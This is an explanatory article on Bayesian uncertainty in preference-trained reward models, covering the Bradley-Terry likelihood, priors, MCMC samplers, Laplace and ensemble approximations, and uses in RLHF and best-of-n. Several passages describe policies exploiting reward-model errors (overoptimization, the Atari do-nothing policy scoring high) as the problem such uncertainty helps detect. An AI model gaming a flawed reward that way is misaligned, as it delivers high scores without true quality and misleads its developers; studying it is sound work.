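# Bayesian uncertainty in reward models learned from preferences, and its use in choosing comparisons and outputs

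## From pairwise choices to a probability distribution over rewards

A reward model is a function, today usually a neural network, that gives an output such as a chatbot's answer a numerical score. Developers fit it to records of which of two outputs people preferred. They usually compute a point estimate, the single reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. A point estimate doesn't show how many other functions would fit the choices nearly as well. A Bayesian treatment instead produces a probability distribution over reward functions, which is wider where the choices constrain the reward less. A developer can use that width to decide which pair of outputs people should compare next, or which output to show a user.

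Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace the standard model of pairwise choice to Zermelo, who wrote about "playing strengths" in 1929, and to Bradley and Terry, who formalised it in 1952. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) lists Davidson and Solomon's 1973 work as the first Bayesian version. Taste tests, chess and team sports were the typical applications for decades.

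Reward models now matter mostly because of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes how developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect choices and fit a reward model to them, and then adjust the language model by reinforcement learning so that its outputs score higher. A penalty usually keeps the adjusted model close to where it started. Best-of-n is a simpler use that leaves the language model unchanged. It generates n outputs for a prompt, scores them, and returns the highest-scoring one. Both uses select for high scores, and an output can score high because it is good or because the reward model is wrong about it. If the selection goes far enough, true quality falls while the modelled reward keeps rising, which is called overoptimization.

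### The likelihood

Each entry in the data consists of a prompt, two outputs and the annotator's choice between them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. Someone asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added a warning that political positions change. The person preferred GPT-4's answer. The entry doesn't record how strong the preference was, or whether the name or the warning decided it.

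The Bradley-Terry model turns such choices into evidence about rewards. It assumes that

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. A difference of 1 gives 0.73, a difference of 2 gives 0.88 and a difference of 3 gives 0.95.

The formula above follows from a simple model of the annotator, who perceives each output's reward with a random error added and picks the output whose perceived reward is higher. If the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve), their difference follows the logistic distribution, which gives the formula. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) build their model this way in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*.

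For a whole dataset D, write cᵢ for the chosen output in comparison i and lᵢ for the rejected one. If the choices are independent once the rewards are given, the probability of the full record is a product:

p(D | r) = ∏ σ(r(cᵢ) − r(lᵢ)).

This product, as a function of r, is the likelihood. Maximum likelihood estimation picks the r that makes it largest. In practice developers minimise the negative logarithm, −Σ log σ(r(cᵢ) − r(lᵢ)), which has the same solution. A pair that the reward model ranks correctly by a margin of 2 adds 0.13 to this loss, a tie adds 0.69, and a pair that it ranks wrongly by a margin of 2 adds 2.13.

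Researchers usually build a reward model from a language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next word with a small layer that outputs one number. If only that last layer is trainable, the reward is a weighted sum of the features the network computes, and the fit is an ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two outputs' features. Even then, there are many weights to fit. The last layer has 4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, one for each feature.

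Maximum likelihood fails when an item wins every comparison it takes part in, because raising its reward always raises the likelihood and the best-fitting reward is infinite. Ford worked out the exact condition for a finite fit in 1957, and Fang and colleagues restate it. However the items are split into two groups, each group must contain an item that has beaten some item in the other. Butler, in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, describes the same failure as fitted win probabilities of exactly 0 or 1.

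Language-model data fail Ford's condition badly, because there is typically one comparison per prompt and most outputs are therefore compared only once. If every output had its own free score, maximizing the likelihood would push every winner's score to infinity. Sharing one set of weights across all outputs helps, since a weight that suits one pair may hurt another. But a network large enough to rank every training pair correctly has the same problem, because multiplying all its rewards by ten raises the likelihood further. According to Lambert, the common practice is to go through the data only once, which stops the growth by ending training rather than by making any assumption about rewards.

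### Prior, posterior and prediction

The Bayesian alternative states an assumption openly. A prior p(r) is a probability distribution over reward functions that describes what one takes to be plausible before seeing any choices. Bayes' theorem combines it with the likelihood to give the posterior:

p(r | D) = p(r) × ∏ σ(r(cᵢ) − r(lᵢ)) / p(D).

The denominator p(D) is a constant that makes the posterior integrate to 1. A posterior sample is one reward function drawn from this distribution. It scores every output, so its rankings are consistent with each other.

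To predict a new choice, one averages the Bradley-Terry probability over the posterior instead of computing it from a single r:

P(A chosen over B | D) = ∫ σ(r(A) − r(B)) p(r | D) dr.

Averaging σ(r(A) − r(B)) over a few hundred posterior samples of the reward function r estimates the posterior predictive probability that A is preferred to B.

Many developers who penalise large weights in a reward model are already using a prior without calling it one. Suppose the prior on each weight θ is normal with mean 0 and variance s². The logarithm of the posterior is then the log-likelihood minus Σθ²/(2s²), up to a constant, so maximising it is the same as maximum likelihood with a penalty on large weights. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, fits its Bayesian last layer this way. The weights of a penalised reward model are therefore the peak of a posterior, but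 a developer who keeps only those weights discards the shape of the posterior around that peak.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) separates a reward model's uncertainty about a choice into aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from irreducible randomness in the data, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and shrinks with more data.

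Lambert's book includes two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish. If readers split evenly between them, the uncertainty is aleatoric, because even someone who knew both rewards exactly couldn't predict which poem the next reader would pick. An example of epistemic uncertainty is a reward model trained only on summaries of Reddit posts that has to score two summaries of a news article. One may be clearly better, and nearly every annotator would say so, but the comparisons in the training data don't determine which one.

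A point estimate can return 0.5 in both cases, but the posteriors differ. For the poems, every posterior sample gives about 0.5. For the news summaries, half the samples might give 0.95 and the other half 0.05, which averages to 0.5. We would therefore learn a lot from another comparison of the summaries and almost nothing from another comparison of the poems.

Some models represent each kind of uncertainty with its own random variable. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) treats the network's internal representation of an output as random to capture ambiguity in the preferences, and the final-layer weights as random to capture ignorance about the reward. In the plain Bradley-Terry model, σ has to account for all the aleatoric uncertainty, including annotators who consistently disagree with each other.

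### What choices cannot fix

The likelihood depends only on differences between rewards, so adding 100 to every reward doesn't change it. In RLHF, annotators compare two answers to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt doesn't change the likelihood either. If an answer to one prompt scores 3 and an answer to another scores 1, the comparisons alone give no reason to think the first is better.

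Classical statisticians remove the freedom to add a constant to every reward by imposing a constraint, such as requiring the rewards to sum to zero or setting one item's reward to zero. A prior makes such a constraint unnecessary. If each reward has its own normal prior centred on 0, the posterior favours rewards near 0 over the same rewards with 100 added to each. The choice of centre is arbitrary, and moving it shifts all the rewards equally without changing any probability of winning.

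The data still provide no information about the constant. Suppose two outputs, A and B, have rewards with independent normal priors of variance 1/2. The variance of the average of the two rewards is 1/4 before any data and remains 1/4 after a million comparisons between A and B, because those comparisons provide no information about the average. The standard deviation of r(A) therefore never falls below 0.5, even when the difference r(A) − r(B) is known almost perfectly. For choosing between outputs, the relevant uncertainty is that of the difference.

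The same constant distorts uncertainty estimates from an ensemble, a set of reward models trained from different starting points whose disagreement is used to approximate the posterior. Suppose one member scores A and B at 1 and 0, and another scores them at 11 and 10. Both make the same prediction about the choice between A and B, yet the standard deviation of A's score across the two is about 7. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a penalty on the square of r(chosen) + r(rejected) for each pair, which pulls every member's scores toward zero, and describes this step as crucial and often overlooked.

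Choices alone also can't determine the scale of the rewards. With a factor β in front of the difference, the choice probability becomes σ(β × (r(A) − r(B))), where β is higher for careful annotators, whose choices are less noisy. Doubling β and halving every reward leaves every probability unchanged, so large rewards with noisy annotators give the same probabilities as small rewards with careful ones. The usual convention sets β = 1, so rewards are measured in units of annotator noise.

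Liu, Lu and Sun let β vary with what is known about the annotator. To separate β from the rewards, they require part of the formula for β to be known in advance and not identically zero. Without this condition, β could be multiplied by any positive factor and the rewards divided by the same factor without changing the choice probabilities.

Once β is 1, the prior's standard deviation determines how widely the choice probabilities are spread. A normal prior with standard deviation 1 on a reward difference puts about 68% of its weight on choice probabilities between 0.27 and 0.73, so most pairs are expected to be fairly close. A standard deviation of 3 widens that range to 0.05–0.95.

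Other priors are possible, and Whelan (2017), in *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons*, tested several against four requirements:

- swapping two items' labels should change nothing;
- swapping wins and losses should change nothing except the sign;
- the prior should integrate to 1;
- an item that has played no games should not affect beliefs about the others.

The last requirement seems especially relevant to language models, which can always produce one more output. It also rules out some standard neutral priors, such as the Jeffreys prior. With that prior, the probability of a particular sequence of results in which two teams win one game each drops from 0.125 to about 0.108 when a third team that has played no games is added. Identical, independent normal priors on the rewards meet all four requirements, as do priors from the generalised logistic family.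 The logistic priors can be read as imaginary data in which each item starts with as many wins as losses against a made-up opponent whose reward is 0. *Ranking with multiple types of pairwise comparisons* (2022) uses the version with one win and one loss per item, which it derives by assuming that an item's probability of beating an average opponent is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1.

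A flat prior, which treats all rewards as equally plausible, doesn't help where maximum likelihood fails. Whelan notes that the resulting posterior can be normalised under Ford's condition, which maximum likelihood also needs.

### Three wins out of three

Suppose annotators compared A and B three times and chose A each time. Let d = r(A) − r(B). The likelihood is σ(d)³, which is 0.125 at d = 0, 0.68 at d = 2 and 0.98 at d = 5. It approaches 1 as d grows, so the maximum-likelihood d is infinite and the fitted model predicts that B will never win.

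Now put a standard normal prior on d, which is what independent normal priors with variance 1/2 on the two rewards imply. The posterior is proportional to

w(d) = e^(−d²/2) × σ(d)³.

This distribution's mean has no simple formula, but because d is the only unknown, a sum over a grid of values is enough to compute it. The table uses values of d spaced 0.5 apart. Values outside its range have too little weight to change the second decimal place of any result.

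| d | e^(−d²/2) | σ(d)³ | w | d × w | d² × w | σ(d) × w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.0 | 0.1353 | 0.0017 | 0.0002 | −0.0005 | 0.0009 | 0.0000 |
| −1.5 | 0.3247 | 0.0061 | 0.0020 | −0.0030 | 0.0044 | 0.0004 |
| −1.0 | 0.6065 | 0.0195 | 0.0118 | −0.0118 | 0.0118 | 0.0032 |
| −0.5 | 0.8825 | 0.0538 | 0.0475 | −0.0237 | 0.0119 | 0.0179 |
| 0.0 | 1.0000 | 0.1250 | 0.1250 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0625 |
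| 0.5 | 0.8825 | 0.2412 | 0.2128 | 0.1064 | 0.0532 | 0.1325 |
| 1.0 | 0.6065 | 0.3907 | 0.2370 | 0.2370 | 0.2370 | 0.1732 |
| 1.5 | 0.3247 | 0.5465 | 0.1774 | 0.2661 | 0.3992 | 0.1451 |
| 2.0 | 0.1353 | 0.6833 | 0.0925 | 0.1850 | 0.3699 | 0.0815 |
| 2.5 | 0.0439 | 0.7893 | 0.0347 | 0.0867 | 0.2167 | 0.0320 |
| 3.0 | 0.0111 | 0.8644 | 0.0096 | 0.0288 | 0.0864 | 0.0091 |
| 3.5 | 0.0022 | 0.9146 | 0.0020 | 0.0070 | 0.0245 | 0.0019 |
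| 4.0 | 0.0003 | 0.9470 | 0.0003 | 0.0013 | 0.0051 | 0.0003 |
| Sum | | | 0.9528 | 0.8793 | 1.4210 | 0.6596 |

Dividing by the total weight gives the results:

- The posterior mean of d is 0.8793 / 0.9528 = 0.92.
- The variance is 1.4210 / 0.9528 − 0.92² = 0.64, so the standard deviation is 0.80.
- The predicted chance that A wins a fourth comparison is 0.6596 / 0.9528 = 0.69.

The chance that B is really the better output is the share of weight below zero. Counting half of the weight at zero itself, the table gives (0.0615 + 0.0625) / 0.9528 = 0.13. This figure is slightly too high, because the curve bends upward to the left of zero and a coarse grid overstates the area under it. With steps of 0.01 the answer is 0.12, while the other three figures don't change. (A Gaussian approximation centred on the posterior's peak also gives 0.13.)

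So three straight wins leave roughly one chance in eight that B is better. The outcome of the fourth comparison has variance 0.69 × 0.31, or about 0.213. Even after only three comparisons, most of this variance is aleatoric. The aleatoric part, 0.190, is the average of σ(d)(1 − σ(d)) over the posterior, which is the randomness that would remain if d were known. The other 0.023 is the variance of σ(d) itself, which more comparisons could remove.

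Much of this comes from the prior. Suppose we replace the normal prior on d with a Beta(1, 1) prior on the win probability, which makes every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) uses this prior for language-model comparisons, partly because it keeps fitted preferences away from 1. A Beta prior needs no grid, because we can update it by adding the wins and losses to its two parameters. After three wins for A, it becomes Beta(4, 1), which gives a 0.8 chance that A wins again and a 1/16 chance that B is better. With the Jeffreys prior, Beta(1/2, 1/2), the chance that A wins again is 0.875.

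The predictions from the two Beta priors converge with more data. After 75 wins in 100 comparisons, both are 0.75 to two decimals. But language-model datasets rarely contain a hundred comparisons of the same pair of outputs, so the prediction for a single pair depends heavily on the prior and the similarity between outputs.

The grid itself doesn't scale. Ten outputs have nine independent reward differences, and thirteen grid points for each would mean about ten billion cells.

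## Sampling the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo

A grid spends almost all its cells on reward functions with negligible posterior weight. Sampling avoids this by visiting mainly the plausible ones.

Sampling or another approximation is necessary because the Bradley-Terry posterior has no closed form under a normal prior. Each comparison multiplies the prior by another logistic factor, and the product is no longer normal, whereas a Beta prior keeps its form after each comparison. The integral p(D) that would normalise the product has no general formula.

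Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws samples from the posterior without computing p(D). It generates a sequence of reward functions, each drawn at random from a distribution that depends on the one before. In the long run, the fraction of the sequence that falls in any region matches that region's posterior probability, so the reward functions in the sequence can serve as posterior samples. For example, the probability that A is better than B is roughly the fraction of samples with r(A) > r(B).

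### Metropolis-Hastings

The oldest version repeats three steps:

1. Add random noise to the current reward function r to get a proposal r′.
2. Divide the prior times the likelihood at r′ by the same product at r. The unknown p(D) cancels.
3. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is below the ratio, move to r′. Otherwise stay at r and record r again.

These steps assume that the sampler is as likely to propose a move from r to r′ as one from r′ to r. If it isn't, Hastings's correction multiplies the ratio by the probability of proposing the reverse move and divides it by the probability of proposing the forward move.

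After three straight wins, the posterior weight w is 0.2128 at d = 0.5. If the chain is at that point and the proposal is d = 1.0, which has weight 0.2370, the ratio exceeds 1 and the chain always moves. If the proposal is d = −0.5, which has weight 0.0475, the chain moves about 22% of the time. The reverse move, from −0.5 to 0.5, is always accepted when proposed. The flows between the two points balance when the chain is at 0.5 about 4.5 times as often as at −0.5, which is the ratio of their posterior weights.

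The size of the noise matters a lot because the chain rejects most large jumps, while small jumps give samples that are nearly copies of each other (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024, *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). In the three-wins example, the chain accepts a jump of 3 in either direction from d = 1.0 about once in a thousand attempts. Adaptive Metropolis reduces the tuning needed by setting the size and shape of the proposals from the chain's history. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, used it to learn how 15 licensed drivers weighed four features of a simulated car's path, such as speed and distance from another car. Each driver answered 100 comparisons, and the chain ran again after each answer.

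### How long to run a chain

The first samples reflect the arbitrary starting point, so practitioners discard them as burn-in. Later samples are still correlated with their neighbours. Suppose a chain on the three-wins posterior always proposes a step of 0.5 up or down. It accepts 75% of its proposals, but successive values have a correlation of 0.85, so a thousand steps estimate the mean of d only about as well as 80 independent draws. Keeping only every twentieth sample saves memory but adds no information.

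A chain mixes well if it moves through the whole posterior quickly. To check this, researchers run several chains from widely separated starting points and compare them. A common statistic, R-hat, compares the variance of the pooled samples with the average variance within each chain. It is close to 1 when the chains have similar distributions. This can also happen when all the chains miss the same region of the posterior, so an R-hat near 1 doesn't prove convergence.

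For reward models, it makes sense to run these checks on reward differences, because a chain may keep drifting slowly along the rewards' undetermined additive constant long after the differences have settled.

### Gibbs sampling with latent variables

Gibbs sampling updates one block of unknowns at a time by drawing it from its exact distribution given all the others, so it needs no proposals and never rejects a move. In the Bradley-Terry model, these conditional distributions are hard to sample from directly, but adding latent (unobserved) variables makes them easy to sample from.

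Caron and Doucet (2010), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference for Generalized Bradley-Terry Models*, write λ = e^r, which turns the chance that A beats B into λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B). This is also the chance that A arrives first in a race where each item's arrival time is exponential with rate λ. For each pair compared n times, their latent variable Z is the total of the n winning times. With a Gamma(a, b) prior on each λ, where b is a rate, the sampler alternates two steps:

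- For every compared pair i and j, draw Z from a gamma distribution with shape n and rate λ_i + λ_j.
- For every item i, draw λ_i from a gamma distribution with shape a plus its number of wins, and rate b plus the sum of the Z values of its pairs.

Once the times are known, estimating a rating is like estimating any rate from a count of events and a total time.

Caron and Doucet compared this approach with a Metropolis-Hastings sampler that had carefully designed proposals, using 500 simulated datasets of rankings of four items. The Metropolis-Hastings sampler did reasonably well with many rankings but poorly with few, when the posterior is widest and most useful. They also applied a version of their approach for rankings to the 2002 NASCAR season. One driver, P. Jones, finished fourth in his only race. His maximum-likelihood rating was 2.74, far above the 0.67 of M. Martin, who averaged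 twelfth over 36 races. The posterior means were 0.11 for Jones (standard deviation 0.48) and 0.79 for Martin (standard deviation 0.17).

The method also handles many items. Caron and Doucet fitted ratings for 8,631 chess players from 65,053 games, using 10,000 iterations with a burn-in of 1,000. The ratings mixed well, but the parameter for drawn games mixed less well because it needed a Metropolis-Hastings step. They also found that the overall scale of λ, which the games don't determine, can slow the chain drastically. Redrawing the scale from its prior at each iteration fixes this, but is unnecessary if only the ratios between ratings matter.

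The gamma scheme requires a separate, independent rating for each item. It doesn't work if the reward is a weighted sum of features, because the items then share weights. Polson, Scott and Windle (2012), in *Bayesian inference for logistic models using Pólya-Gamma latent variables*, solved the problem for logistic likelihoods in general. They showed that

σ(ψ) = ½ e^(ψ/2) ∫ e^(−ωψ²/2) p(ω) dω,

where ω is a positive random variable with a Pólya-Gamma distribution (an infinite weighted sum of gamma variables). With ω fixed, the factor containing ψ has the shape of a normal density, so a normal prior gives a normal posterior. The sampler draws one ω per comparison given the current weights, then draws all the weights together from a multivariate normal distribution.

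For the three wins, d given the three ω values is normal with variance 1/(1 + ω₁ + ω₂ + ω₃) and a mean 1.5 times that variance. If the chain is at d = 0.5, each ω has mean 0.245. If all three ω values equal that mean, the next d has mean 0.86 and standard deviation 0.76. These are close to the full posterior's mean of 0.92 and standard deviation of 0.80, so a single step can cross most of the posterior.

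Polson and colleagues found a well-tuned Metropolis-Hastings sampler slightly faster than their own method for simple models with plentiful data, but theirs was fastest in almost every other case. They also cite a proof by Choi and Hobert that their chain converges at a geometric rate from any starting point. Convergence can still be slow when the outcomes are very lopsided. If A had beaten B 10,000 times out of 10,000, each step would move d by about 0.05 while the posterior's standard deviation was 0.35, so one independent draw would take well over a hundred steps.

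The weights can have any normal prior, including one that correlates related items so that they share information. *Comparative Judgement Modeling to Map Forced Marriage at Local Levels* (2022) uses a Pólya-Gamma sampler with correlated priors for local wards, and reports better mixing and faster convergence than earlier samplers. In *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues apply the method to teachers' comparisons of student work. They force the ratings to sum to zero and infer their spread from the data. They write each rating as a common scale times an item-specific value and sample the two separately, so that every update is an exact draw.

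### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses the gradient of the log posterior to propose long moves that the chain will usually accept. It treats the current weights as the position of a particle and the negative log posterior as the height of the ground. It gives the particle a random push, simulates its path in small steps, and proposes the end point. The acceptance test corrects for errors in the simulation. In the three-wins example, the gradient is −d + 3(1 − σ(d)), which is 0.63 at d = 0.5 and −2.86 at d = 3. On either side, it accelerates the particle towards the bulk of the posterior.

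The user has to choose a step size and a path length. If the path is too short, the method behaves like a random walk, and if it is too long, the particle turns back and computation is wasted. The no-U-turn sampler stops extending a path when it starts to double back, and implementations normally tune the step size during the burn-in. The method works with any smooth prior and likelihood, including those for which nobody has found convenient latent variables. It mixes badly when the posterior has separate peaks. It also mixes badly when the posterior is much narrower in some places than in others, because no single step size suits every region.

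### Updating after each new answer

All these samplers produce a list of reward functions, not a formula that the next comparison can update, so a new answer generally requires a new run. Predicting how each possible answer would change the posterior takes many more runs. Jayasinghe and colleagues point out that 20 items form 190 pairs with two possible outcomes each, so choosing one comparison would take 380 runs. They use an analytical approximation for that step instead.

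In *Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation*, Biyik, Yao and colleagues (2023) instead sample from the posterior over a user's tastes with Metropolis-Hastings or Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, then fit a simpler distribution to the samples by maximum likelihood. Their system asks users about films, and the fitted distribution serves as the prior for the next question. In a simulated recommender with 10,000 items, this method tracked users' true tastes better than a normal distribution centred on the posterior's peak. Alternating several times between drawing a small batch of samples and refitting the distribution also worked better than fitting it once to a large batch, both in the simulation and on real film ratings. Both experiments used simulated users to answer the questions.

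### Bayesian reward extrapolation

*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) applied this kind of sampling to neural reward models. Earlier Bayesian methods inferred rewards from an expert's actions and had to solve a reinforcement learning problem for every proposed reward function, which took more than ten hours per sample for an Atari game. Learning from comparisons avoids this step because the Bradley-Terry likelihood depends only on the total reward of each recorded game.

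The data were 12 recordings of mediocre play per game, ranked by the true score, which gives 66 pairs. The method first trains a network to turn each screen into 64 features. The training tasks include predicting the player's action, predicting what happens next, reconstructing the screen, and ranking the recordings. The method then freezes the network and defines the reward of a screen s as w·φ(s), where φ(s) is its feature vector and w holds the 64 weights of the last layer.

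The total reward of a recording is w·Φ, where Φ is the sum of the feature vectors of its screens. Φ doesn't change during sampling, so the program computes it once and stores it. Scoring a proposal then takes 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications and 66 logistic terms, and the program doesn't have to run every screen of every recording through the network again. A laptop produced 100,000 samples in about five minutes without using its graphics processor.

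Brown and colleagues ran 200,000 Metropolis-Hastings steps, discarded the first 5,000 and kept every twentieth after that. At each step, they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to each weight (0.05 for the game Seaquest) and rescaled w to length 1. With 64 weights, the smaller noise setting moves w by only about 0.04 per step. If the rankings constrained w only weakly, 200,000 steps would be equivalent to fewer than a hundred independent draws, although a narrower posterior would need fewer steps per independent draw. Brown and colleagues list rapid mixing among the assumptions behind their results.

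They used the samples in two ways. First, they trained game-playing policies on the posterior's mean reward and on its most probable reward. These beat the best recording in all five games, and beat a policy trained on an earlier point-estimate method in three. It's unclear which of the two rewards was better. In the racing game Enduro, one scored 488 and the other 135, but the paper's main text and appendix give them opposite labels.

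Second, they computed a policy's predicted total reward under every sample and took the 5th percentile as a cautious lower bound, to test for policies that exploit errors in the reward model. In many of these games, a player who does nothing survives for a long time, and a reward function that gives a small positive value for each moment of survival would fit the rankings.

| Game and policy | Mean predicted reward | 5th percentile | True score |
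|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, best partly trained policy | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider, doing nothing | 102.5 | −1,557 | 0 |
| Breakout, policy trained on the peak reward | 98.2 | −370 | 401 |
| Breakout, doing nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Seaquest, best partly trained policy | 55.8 | 25.3 | 888 |
| Seaquest, doing nothing | 2,472 | 843 | 0 |

The bound worked in Beam Rider, where ranking by the mean alone would have favoured doing nothing. In Breakout, it rated an excellent policy as riskier than doing nothing, probably because none of the recordings showed play nearly that good. It failed in Seaquest because at least 95% of the samples gave the do-nothing policy a very high reward. Adding one ranked recording of a player doing nothing corrected the Seaquest ordering, and two extra recordings corrected Breakout. The 64 features could therefore express the right ordering, but the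 original rankings had produced samples that agreed on the wrong one.

### Where exact sampling is practical

MCMC is a good default when the unknowns are the scores of up to several thousand items, or the weights of a few dozen features. It is also feasible for the last layer of a language-model reward model. With 4,096 features and 100,000 comparisons, evaluating the likelihood once takes about 400 million multiplications, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo needs roughly twice that for a gradient. Pólya-Gamma sampling is less suitable at this size, because each step builds a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix from all the comparisons, which takes about a trillion multiplications.

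Sampling only the last layer leaves out uncertainty about the features. Katz and colleagues instead sampled the weights of their hand-written features first, then trained a small network to add another feature. This improved predictions for 14 of the 15 drivers, but they trained the network and the final weights by gradient descent, so the improved reward function was again a point estimate.

Sampling all the weights of a language model is much harder. The steps have to run one after another, and both the proposals and the mixing slow down as the network grows, as Brown and Niekum (2019) noted in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, an early version of the Atari work. One exact gradient of the log posterior requires a full pass through the data, which is about as much computation as the usual single-pass training run, and a single Hamiltonian proposal may need dozens of gradients.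 Metropolis-Hastings avoids gradients but would need tiny steps in billions of dimensions. Using a random batch of comparisons at each step would take far less computation, but the ordinary acceptance rule would then no longer lead to the exact posterior. Storing a thousand samples of a 7-billion-parameter model would also take about 14 terabytes at two bytes per weight.

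## Approximate posteriors for neural reward models

Because MCMC is too slow for a whole language model, researchers use faster approximations to the posterior. Some researchers assume the posterior has a convenient form, usually a normal distribution, and compute only its parameters. Others train several reward models and treat each one as a posterior sample. Most also keep the bulk of the network fixed.

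### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a normal distribution that has the same peak and the same curvature at the peak. Suppose only the last layer of a reward model is trainable, so an output's reward is θ·φ, where φ is its feature vector and θ holds the weights. For comparison i, let xᵢ be the chosen output's features minus the rejected output's. With a normal prior of variance s² on each weight, the negative log posterior is, up to a constant, the same penalised loss as before:

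L(θ) = −Σ log σ(θ·xᵢ) + |θ|²/(2s²).

The calculation then has three steps:

1. Find the weights θ̂ that minimise L.
2. Compute the matrix of second derivatives of L at θ̂, called the Hessian: H = Σ wᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ + I/s², where wᵢ = σ(θ̂·xᵢ)(1 − σ(θ̂·xᵢ)).
3. Replace L with its second-order Taylor expansion around θ̂. The first-order term is zero at the minimum, so L(θ) ≈ L(θ̂) + ½(θ − θ̂)ᵀH(θ − θ̂). A normal distribution with mean θ̂ and covariance H⁻¹ has exactly this negative log density.

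Adding the outer product xᵢxᵢᵀ, weighted by wᵢ, to H narrows the posterior along the direction in which the two outputs differ. The weight is 0.25 when the fitted rewards are equal and 0.018 when they differ by 4, so a comparison that the model already predicts confidently adds little to H.

A posterior sample is θ̂ plus a draw from a zero-mean normal distribution with covariance H⁻¹. Sampling is often unnecessary, because the reward difference between two outputs is also normal, with variance xᵀH⁻¹x, where x is the difference between their features. Building H takes about as much computation as one step of the Pólya-Gamma sampler, but the Laplace approximation requires building it only once.

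For three wins out of three with a standard normal prior, the posterior peaks where d = 3(1 − σ(d)), which gives d = 0.88. The curvature of the negative log posterior there is 1 + 3 × 0.707 × 0.293 = 1.62, so the approximate standard deviation is 1/√1.62 = 0.79. The exact posterior has mean 0.92 and standard deviation 0.80. The approximate mean is slightly low because the exact posterior has a longer tail on the right.

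The error is larger with a weaker prior. If the prior standard deviation is 3, the exact posterior has mean 3.02 and standard deviation 1.86, while the Laplace approximation gives 2.35 and 1.69. The approximation gives an 8% chance that B is the better output, when the correct figure is 3%. It also misses any posterior peaks other than the one it is centred on, which is a problem for full networks because their posteriors can have many peaks, while that of a last-layer model has only one.

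*RewardUQ* uses a common shortcut, setting every wᵢ to 1. Each new answer then updates H by adding one outer product, without recomputing the whole sum. But the true weights never exceed 0.25, so the shortcut always makes the posterior too narrow. In the three-wins example, H becomes 4 and the standard deviation falls from 0.79 to 0.50. The shortcut also treats a comparison with a nearly certain answer as being as informative as one that could go either way.

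### Low-rank adapters

The Laplace approximation can also cover weights deeper in the network, such as those in a low-rank adapter (LoRA). The adapter adds a trainable product BA to a frozen weight matrix W, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 16 has 131,072 weights, compared with 16.8 million in W itself.

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, trained adapters on a 70-million-parameter reward model and then applied the Laplace approximation to the adapter weights. The reward isn't linear in these weights, so they used a linear approximation around the fitted values:

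r(y) ≈ r̂(y) + g(y)·(θ − θ̂).

Here r̂(y) is the fitted reward of output y, and g(y) is the gradient of that reward with respect to the adapter weights. The gradient takes the place of the feature vector, so the reward of y has variance g(y)ᵀΣg(y), where Σ is the covariance of the weights. Yang and colleagues note that this linear approximation usually predicts better than running the network with sampled weights. They used the variance to lower the scores of uncertain outputs in best-of-n.

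Scoring an output now requires a gradient as well as a forward pass. A full covariance matrix for one rank-16 adapter of the size above would have 17 billion entries, so practical versions store a simplified one. The method accounts for some uncertainty about the features, but only the part that comes from small changes to the fitted weights.

Yang and colleagues also fitted a Laplace approximation around each member of an ensemble. They treated the members' rewards as independent and computed the variance of their average, so ten members with equal variances give a tenth of the variance of one. That seems hard to justify as a posterior, because if each member is a plausible reward function, training more of them gives no more information about the true reward. If the ensemble were treated as a mixture, its variance would be the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their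 mean rewards.

### Ensembles

The members of an ensemble start from different random weights and are usually trained on the data in different orders. Sometimes each member also gets its own random resample of the data. A member picked at random serves as a posterior sample.

Training K full reward models takes K times as much compute as training one, so developers often train multiple copies of only a small part of the network. *RewardUQ* tests ensembles of 20 small networks on top of one frozen language model, and ensembles of eight sets of low-rank adapters.

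Disagreement among ensemble members resembles posterior uncertainty because fitting the comparisons leads all members to make similar predictions about familiar outputs. On unfamiliar outputs, their predictions depend more on their random initializations, so disagreement tends to be largest where the posterior is widest.

It can still be far too small, as a simple example shows. Suppose an unknown quantity d has a standard normal prior, and someone measures it once, with standard normal noise, and gets y. The exact posterior has mean y/2 and variance 1/2. Now suppose each ensemble member fits d to the measurement by least squares:

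- Without a penalty, every member ends at y, so the variance is 0.
- With a penalty on d², every member ends at y/2, so the variance is still 0.
- With a penalty on (d − d₀)², where d₀ is the member's own random start drawn from the prior, each member ends at (y + d₀)/2 and the variance is 1/4.
- If each member also fits its own noisy copy of the measurement, y + ε with ε standard normal, it ends at (y + ε + d₀)/2. The variance is 1/2, and the members are exact posterior samples.

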